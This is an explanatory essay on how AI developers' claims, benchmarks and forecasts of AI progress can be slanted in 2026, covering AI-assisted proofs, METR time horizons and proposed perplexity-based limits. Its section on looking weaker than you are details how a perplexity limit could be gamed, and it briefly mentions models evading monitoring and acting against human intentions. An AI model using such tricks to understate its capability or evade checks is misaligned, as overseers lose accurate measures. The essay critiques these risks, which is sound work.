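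OpenAI also classed only 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, as fully solved, and another 27% as solved in special cases. Anyone who reports that AI "solved 372 open problems" is claiming more than OpenAI did. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so for the rest outsiders can't see what people told the model or how much they helped it. Leech and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not use enormous teams of agents, because the computing time was modest, at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use per result.

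Whether the results matter depends on their intended purpose. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of them. The release included a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout computing, but the gain is so small that he does not expect anyone to deploy it soon. He thinks people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics eventually helps science and technology. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of open problems that mathematicians have sorted into tiers of significance. Ratings made in advance make it harder for developers to oversell a minor result and for sceptics to dismiss a problem as easy after AI has solved it.

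### Yang–Mills: a correct proof and missing credit

Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a physicist's blog post, dates the original theory to 1954. Physicists have used the quantum version successfully for decades, but nobody had proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had proved this.

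The company asked five outside experts to check the work and explain it to other scientists. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the strong force, chairs the committee. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote the official description of the Yang–Mills problem for the million-dollar Millennium Prize.

In their committee's statement of 25 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accept OpenAI's result. They explain that the hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests and the submission passed them, so OpenAI's claim was true, although the formal theorem it first offered did not quite support it.

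Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work on which the construction rests. Without proper credit, readers cannot tell whether a system completed a construction that people had mostly worked out or built one from scratch, which would show more ability.

The omission favours OpenAI but may not have been deliberate, since a model writing up its own proof may cite badly, as may a person in a hurry. A month before the committee's criticism, OpenAI described the manuscripts in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* as "a form of raw research data" that outside experts would help turn into scientific understanding. On that view, incomplete credit can be fixed later. But OpenAI also called the results "new discoveries" on the same page, and people normally expect someone announcing a discovery to have checked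 for earlier work.

OpenAI also had reason to know that credit was a sensitive subject. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that mathematicians had accused the company in September of trying to upstage them on another very hard problem.

The announcement also covered more than the committee accepted. The committee first checked pure Yang–Mills theory, which has no quarks. OpenAI's page also covers quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks, and "completions of the Standard Model" of particle physics. The committee released the remaining material on 25 November, marked as unassessed. The Millennium Prize also requires proof of a "mass gap", roughly a minimum energy for the particles in Yang–Mills theory, which was still unproven.

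On 3 November, eight days after the announcement, Douglas and colleagues were still withholding the Lean proof while they checked it, so other researchers could not judge the work for themselves. Critics quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, saw "no scientific reason" for further delay. The faults the committee found are a fair argument for checking first. Still, OpenAI got its headlines while outsiders could not read the proof, and a later note about missing credit is unlikely to reach as many people. The committee has since stopped delaying releases until physicists agree on a policy.

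### Who found the CRISPR-like system?

Bacteria use a system called CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists have turned it into a tool for editing genes. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR by searching DNA databases for 21 hours. Hunt (2026) reported for CNN, in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that the agents had noticed an unusual DNA pattern in viruses.

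Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery Anthropic announced was "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. The team had been sharing that work with Claude, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a *New York Times* report carried by *The Irish Times*. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

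Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. If that is right, it rules out the most obvious ways the Copenhagen work could have leaked. The two groups could have made the same discovery independently, which happens often in science and is especially likely when both search similar databases for CRISPR-like systems. Even then, Anthropic's finding would be new to the published literature but already known to some researchers who study these systems.

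The reply does not address Mestre's suspicion about human guidance. A 21-hour search begins after someone has decided what to look for and where. To judge how much Claude contributed, outsiders would need the instructions, the record of any earlier searches, and an account of who chose this pattern from everything the agents found.

Some of the disagreement may come from the wording of the claim. The phrase "Claude-led" in CNN's headline allows for much more human help than the claim, mentioned in the *Irish Times* summary, that the AI made the breakthrough "independently".

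As of early October, nobody knew what the system did. Its genes are arranged similarly to those of CRISPR, which is only a reason to investigate it, but the comparison encourages readers to imagine another gene-editing tool.

### How "intrinsic" is GPT-6's protein design?

An announcement may play down information that appears on the same page. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. Specialized biology models usually do this work. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets.

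The word "intrinsic" suggests that the ability lies in GPT-6 itself. However, specialized models helped supply the proteins' sequences and choose which candidates to test. OpenAI disclosed this in the announcement, but people who see only the title will not know it. A fair test of whether the ability is intrinsic would give the same specialized models the same targets and number of laboratory tests without GPT-6.2. If they did about as well, most of the ability would lie in those models.

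About 11% of the protein designs bound their targets, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. That rate can be good enough, because a laboratory often needs only one protein that works. If each design had an independent 11% chance, a batch of 20 would contain at least one success about 90% of the time.

An average can also hide large differences between targets. If OpenAI had tested the same number of designs on each target, a rate of 51% on one easy target and 1% on each of the other four would average 11%. Binding is also an early step in developing a medicine, and a protein that binds to its target may still be useless as one.

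### A discovery that held up

Disputes attract attention, so these cases are a poor guide to how often announcements mislead. Some of the largest claims of late 2026 have held up well.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, a formula closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread out. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the inputs that make the function zero all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis places them on the centre line, at ½. In its October release OpenAI proved that none lie to the right of 7/8. By symmetry, none lie to the left of 1/8, so the proof rules out a quarter of the strip. Nobody had previously ruled out a part of the strip of any fixed width.

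Many specialists had expected much less from AI. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer called OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems "deeply creative". He recognized in them a favourite technique of his and two papers that use it.

Just over six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis while working with internal Claude models. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library have full confidence in the proof. The statement is much easier to check than the Yang–Mills one because the library already defines the zeta function. OpenAI's weaker theorem took only nine lines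 to state.

The proof is correct and new, and few results in mathematics matter more. djbinder credits it to Alpöge "working with internal Claude models", which is a smaller claim than saying an AI did it alone. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) is less careful, attributing the proof to "an AI" without mentioning Alpöge. The same post contrasts more than 500 recent AI proofs with just 95 by humans since 2000. Mathematicians publish thousands of proofs every year, so the figure of 95 can only refer to some list of famous problems.

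The post also quotes djbinder's count that 88 of the 300 most-discussed problems were solved in 2026 by AI systems "or by people working with them", and seven by people alone. This is strong evidence that AI has changed mathematics, but the 88 include both problems that a model solved by itself and problems that an expert solved with a model's help. A company deciding whether it still needs the expert would want those counted separately.

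## How do slanted claims affect forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters combine the scores of many models into a trend and extend it, so a slant in those scores can mislead people about future models as well as the ones tested. How much the slant distorts a forecast depends partly on its size, but mostly on whether it is growing.

The best-known trend comes from METR, which calculates a time horizon for each model. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays specialists to attempt tasks, mostly in software, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve:

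log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub>(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the model's ability, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

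In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

### How a slant moves the date

Suppose the best model's true horizon is 20 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. If every report overstates the horizon by a factor b, a forecaster will expect each milestone too early by

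3.6 × log<sub>2</sub>(b) months

For b = 1.5, that is about 2.1 months. The growth rate doesn't change, because every point on the graph is too high by the same proportion.

If the overstatement grows from a factor of 1 to 1.5 over a year, the true horizon doubles 12 / 3.6 = 3.33 times, and the growing overstatement adds log<sub>2</sub>(1.5), or 0.58 of a doubling. The forecaster sees 3.92 doublings and calculates a doubling time of 12 / 3.92, about 3.1 months. If an understatement grows at the same pace, the forecaster sees only 2.75 doublings and calculates 4.4 months.

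The table gives the forecast waiting time for a model that can do a month of human work (160 hours) or a year of it (2,000 hours):

| Slant in the reports | Apparent doubling time (months) | Wait for 160 hours (months) | Wait for 2,000 hours (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 10.8 | 23.9 |
| Constant overstatement | 3.6 | 8.7 | 21.8 |
| Growing overstatement | 3.1 | 7.4 | 18.6 |
| Constant understatement | 3.6 | 12.9 | 26.0 |
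| Growing understatement | 4.4 | 15.7 | 31.6 |

A constant slant throws the forecast off by 2.1 months however distant the milestone is. A growing slant causes a larger error the further ahead the forecaster looks. The growing understatement causes the largest error here, putting the year-long task nearly eight months too late. When a slant stops growing, reported progress slows for a while, and forecasters could mistake this for a real slowdown.

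Academic tests probably understate AI capabilities by a growing margin, because the models they use have improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best available models.

### How reliable is METR's trend?

METR doesn't sell models, but its measurements can be wrong for other reasons, and those errors would affect forecasts in the same way. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the time horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 and move forecast dates by about 4.3 months. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

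ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers. If it did, the programmers would have finished unusually quickly, making those tasks look shorter than they are. METR would then understate the newest models' abilities most, because those models are the ones that complete such tasks.

Changing the test tasks can affect a forecast more than a moderate slant in the claims. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 to 131 days (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), although the new figure was just inside the old one's margin of error. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models on both sets and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If a forecaster combined old scores for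 early models with new scores for later ones, progress would appear to speed up partly because the tasks had changed.

Forecasters also tend to treat every doubling of a model's time horizon as equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that models had almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with half-hour ones. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They note that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate of the time instead.

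### Whose scores do forecasters use?

METR runs the tests itself, so a developer cannot choose the tasks or publish only its best attempt. But METR still needs some help from developers. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

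Other forecasts use a mixture of sources. Ho and colleagues extended their combined ability score to October 2028 by assuming that it would keep rising at the same rate. Such combined measures can include both developers' and outsiders' scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) warns that public tables mix the two even when the testers used different effort settings, prompts or graders. It also notes that the scores a developer publishes with a new model are a small fraction of those it collected.

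*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, used METR's horizons. It also included a target for the coding benchmark SWE-bench, on which developers usually report their own results. *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, quotes the project as calling METR's test the best one available for "extrapolating to very capable AIs".

Costa's audit suggests that public forecasts may depend more on METR's measurements than on developers' scores. Of 71 measurements in the sample, 52 came from METR and only one from a vendor. Costa chose the sample for a particular analysis, so these shares may not hold for forecasting in general. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods, says forecasters can be more confident when several independent trends agree. But trends based on the same METR tasks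 will share any errors in those tasks.

Forecasts based on computing power depend on what developers disclose. In Costa's sample, 19 of the 27 closed models, including every one from 2026, had no estimate of the computation used to train them. Only seven of the 62 models in the full sample had both a training computation estimate and a METR horizon.

Independent testing is also getting harder. METR warned in May 2026 that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks, and its November update added longer and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse when success depended on judgment. METR asked the models to design new AI tests, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A trend based on tasks that a computer can check may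 therefore be a poor guide to AI progress in research, where people have to choose promising questions.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger version of this criticism. OpenAI and Google have published estimates of the longest tasks their models can complete in the companies' own work. Naam compared these with estimates based on benchmark scores, at an 80% success rate for both. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing.

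If the factor of 33 were constant, forecasts for real work would be about 18 months too early. Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could do. If 15% of the tasks in a company's records were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR has also long cautioned that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that its horizons describe what a newcomer to a project, rather than an experienced employee, could do. Naam's comparison is therefore better evidence that people misread METR's graph than that METR overstated its results. The comparison also relies on figures that only OpenAI and Google can check.

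### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI makes AI research faster, forecasts based on past trends will underestimate the pace of progress. Outsiders have little evidence about whether this is happening, because the research takes place inside companies and often uses unreleased models.

Google DeepMind said in the safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026) that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. It reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

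On 29 November the *Financial Times* published an interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in making the Gemini 4 models better and releasing them faster. He did not say that it worked without people. *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) reports that he also linked it to the laboratory's stronger position among its competitors.

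Both statements could be true. Suppose each improvement now takes twice as much work as before AI helped, and AI does half of that work. People then do as much work per improvement as they did before, and progress continues at the same pace. AI would be a major factor in the gains without speeding them up. AI may also have helped more with the later Gemini 4 models than with Argon. The explanations of Argon's gains are harder to reconcile. Google credited computing power and investment in October, and Kavukcuoglu's explanation in November covered the whole Gemini 4 series.

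Each statement is slanted as one would expect for its audience. Regulators and outside testers read safety reports to judge whether a model is close to a capability threshold, while readers of the *Financial Times* include investors and customers. Two statements are too few to show that the incentives caused the difference. Google could clear up much of the doubt by publishing its internal measure for the later models, which would show whether progress had sped up.

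Anthropic gave METR much more access, letting it examine internal data and interview staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause.

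The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers, which is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which ones depended on the removed evidence. But Anthropic had also recently sold shares to the public, so it had reason to welcome a report of rapid progress.

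The main public evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores for its own models. A slant in that index could explain the whole 1.9-fold increase only if it grew by nearly 11 months' worth of ordinary progress in a single year. Ho and colleagues' comparison found a much smaller effect, with models looking two to three months better on publicized benchmarks. A slant could more easily explain the difference between 1.9 and, say, 1.6.

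In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the speed-up is clear only when the index includes unreleased models. From public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change. Outsiders had underestimated the effect. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast during the year.

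Staff may also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source programmers expected AI tools to cut their task times by 24%. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. The tools are now far better, so the trial is a poor guide to today's speed-up, but it is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that such trials have become harder to run because programmers who rely heavily on AI may refuse to work without it, and a trial that leaves them out would underestimate the benefit.

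### Forecasts that missed

Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions, but the best-documented misses do not seem to come from slanted scores. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) revisited a scenario in which larger training runs would raise the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon that month was less than a third as long. At 2025's rate of progress, the scenario was about eight months too early, nearly four times the error that a constant 1.5-fold overstatement would cause. The scenario overestimated how much larger training runs would help.

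According to a forum comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the best SWE-bench score had to reach 85% by the end of that month to match the *AI 2027* scenario, but it was about 75%. If developers' scores were inflated, the true shortfall was larger. By November 2026, Mowshowitz considered progress several months ahead of the scenario, based on METR's findings at Anthropic. Naam used the companies' records of real work and found progress far behind the scenario.

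A forecaster may also give up on a good prediction too soon. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 15 to 40. When METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 early that year, the forecaster concluded that the forecast had been too low. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks again by then.

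## How do slanted claims affect government decisions and public warnings?

A slanted claim changes a government decision only if officials hear it, believe it and act differently because of it. The evidence for these steps is uneven. Journalists documented an official meeting held within days of a company's announcement, but it is much harder to show that an exaggerated abstract changed a law, or that too many warnings made the public stop listening.

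### What officials told the banks about Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several large banks to the Treasury to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced the same week. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about possible risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). OODA Loop lists the chief executives of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo as present. The executives were already in Washington for an industry board meeting.

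Most of these details come from anonymous sources, but Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News and said that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). According to Hoodline (2026), the two officials pressed the banks to check their defences and contingency plans, and to assume that hackers with AI might move faster than any they had seen. The agencies and banks would not say what steps might follow.

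The officials probably had little independent evidence. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that Anthropic decided against a public release because of its own internal tests. Epoch AI's comparison of the model with others did not exist yet, since it uses data from May. But Anthropic had worked with the federal government on the restricted release, so officials may have known more than the public did.

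The announcement clearly led to the meeting. It is less clear that any slant in it affected what the officials or banks did, since most of the claims about attacks later held up. Anthropic's estimate that rivals needed six to 18 months to catch up was probably exaggerated. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, and a bank that took the estimate literally might have planned to finish its repairs in six months, though it is an assumption that any bank did.

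On 15 April the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell published a memo on the meeting, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), which said that the model's abilities posed risks for all companies. A reader of Anthropic's announcement, news of the meeting and the memo might think that three organizations had independently reached the same conclusion, even if all three relied mainly on Anthropic's tests.

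### From a test result to a policy document

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University policy brief, offers officials a way to check a claim before they act on it. They should ask what exactly the developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as their main example. This benchmark has 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and experts with PhDs get about 65% of them right. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer such questions in those three sciences. To claim that it can answer specialist questions across science, a developer would need tests in other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and questions with open-ended answers. GPQA gives little support to the broadest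 claim, that the model has general graduate-level reasoning. For that, a developer would need to show that GPQA scores correlate with results on other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles, and on real graduate exams.

The same questions would have helped the banks. Finding thousands of flaws in browsers and operating systems doesn't show that a model can get through a bank's defences unnoticed. Showing that would require a test on a defended network.

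Officials could misuse the method by treating an unsupported claim as a false one. In 2025, Salaudeen and colleagues warned against concluding that a model reasons like an expert mathematician because it can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition. They were right that the evidence didn't support that conclusion. But a little over a year later, Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude models. An official who had read the warning as a forecast that models would remain incapable of expert mathematics would have been badly unprepared.

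Salaudeen and colleagues write that the gap between tests and claims is "driving misguided policy decisions and investment choices", but they don't name a decision that went wrong, so this link is assumed. They cite Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, which they say uses benchmark performance to classify risk. As adopted in 2024, the article mentions benchmarks, but it also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whatever its benchmark scores.

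A law can also rest on an outdated idea of how AI improves. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that efforts to regulate frontier AI largely assumed that progress comes from larger pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer.

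Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that by Anthropic's figures, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California's SB 53 uses that number to define a frontier model. If Anthropic counts computation as the law does, most of its 2026 models fall outside the definition. Outsiders had assumed that such models used far more computation, so secrecy seems to have misled them more than exaggeration did.

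Academic papers could mislead lawmakers in the same way. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the typical tested model is about 15 ECI points behind the best one by the time a paper comes out, while the best models improve by about 12.5 points a year. If an official report cites the paper a year later, the tested model is about 27 points behind the best one, more than three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This calculation is not evidence that a particular law relied on an outdated paper. Establishing that would require tracing a provision back to the paper its drafters cited and the model tested in it.

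### When a number triggers a limit

Developers normally want their models to look capable. But if a law or agreement stops them from training or releasing a model that scores above some threshold, they gain by making the score look lower.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed such a limit in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has N tokens, and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came in position i. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

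L = −(1/N) Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>

and the perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. Better predictions give a lower L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 41% would have a loss of about 0.90, and one that gave 50% would have a loss of about 0.69.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on "perplexity and other measurements", and not cross it until a concrete milestone shows that they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards before each step up.

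Perplexity has some advantages as a measure. It doesn't run out of hard questions, as many benchmarks do, and it tracks what models have learned more closely than the amount of training computation does, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Pachocki also gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress by publishing its figures, which is some evidence that he meant the proposal seriously.

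Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's loss figures with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The last column below adds a hypothetical limit of 0.88:

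| Model | Loss | Capability score | Would the limit stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | No |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

The limit would stop GPT-4.5 but allow o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A regulator who watched only loss would have thought that progress had nearly stopped.

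### How to look weaker than you are

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game the number. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a developer could change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable.

A crude trick shows how cheap this could be. Suppose a developer moves 6% of the model's probability at every step to a symbol that never appears in the test text. Every correct token now gets 94% of its former probability, so the loss becomes

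L − ln 0.94 = L + 0.062

A model with a true loss of 0.69 would have a reported loss of 0.75 and stay outside Pachocki's window. Customers would notice no difference, because the developer could block the symbol when the model is in use. An inspector with full access would catch this trick, but a change hidden in the training process would be harder to spot. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov gives the simpler example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however capable it is.

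The way a model divides text into tokens can also distort the comparison, even if no one intends to cheat. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, but the second splits it into 30% more tokens. If the first has a loss of 0.90 per token, the second has a loss of 0.69, because the same total loss is spread over more tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. OpenAI employees quickly replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. Measuring loss per character, for example, would remove the problem.

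In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman also argued that a developer could raise perplexity with only a trivial loss of useful ability. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but reasonably thought perplexity was still harder to game than most alternatives. Kaplan also wants developers to track the finished model's overall capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer could lower the capability score by testing the model with weak prompts or too few attempts, and a company facing a limit would have reason to report low figures for the other two. Kaplan's suggestion to place outside auditors inside the laboratories addresses this problem more directly than the choice of metric does.

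His third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes Anthropic's reply, which includes the point that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

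To estimate how much progress might continue under a limit, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, using a measure of perplexity that doesn't depend on how each model splits text. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 ECI points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. At those rates, a ten-point gain would take about 17 months under a limit instead of nine. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models. Companies subject to a limit would also put more effort into methods it didn't cover, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

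### Are calls for limits regulatory capture?

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for frontier laboratories. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the proposal's main principles, including risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI that helps build its successors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", which occurs when an industry shapes rules to serve itself at the public's expense.

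The charge has a sound economic basis. Rules often have fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.5% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and half the revenue of one earning $100 million. Amodei's rules would spare a small company that never tried to train a frontier model, but they could deter one that hoped to catch up. Anthropic would also help shape public ideas about which dangers matter and which tests count, and it knows more about its own models than any legislator.

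However, some of the rules would hurt Anthropic considerably. Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would most slow the companies with the strongest internal models. Faisal reports that Anthropic had already delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. That delay is a real disadvantage, though looking responsible may also be useful to a company preparing for regulation.

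Amodei's competitors have made similar calls. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He also signed the July open letter asking the US government to help pace AI development. These calls make it less likely that Anthropic simply wants to hold back OpenAI, but the charge that the leading companies would all benefit if the rules kept newcomers out remains unanswered.

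The perplexity dispute shows that a self-interested argument can also be sound. Without an adjustment for tokens, OpenAI's measure would restrict Anthropic sooner, and Anthropic objected to relying on it. But the strongest evidence in Kaplan's objection is OpenAI's own data on o3 and GPT-4.5, which anyone can assess without trusting his motives. The charge of regulatory capture should be judged the same way. It is a good reason to examine whom a rule would burden and who would escape it, but it can't show whether the danger behind the rule is real.

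### Do false alarms destroy trust?

Critics of AI warnings often assume that exaggeration will make people ignore real dangers. Jones worries about this, and Bowman made a similar argument about experts who keep playing down what AI can do. Both are predicting how people will react, not measuring it.

Extending the earlier calculation about warnings can show how a reasonable listener might respond to false alarms. As before, 20% of models are dangerous, and companies warn about 90% of those. A careful company also warns about 10% of its harmless models, while an alarmist company warns about 60% of them. The listener at first thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or alarmist.

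| What has happened so far | Chance that the company is alarmist | Chance that the next warning is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 39% |
| One false alarm | 86% | 30% |
| Two false alarms | 97% | 28% |

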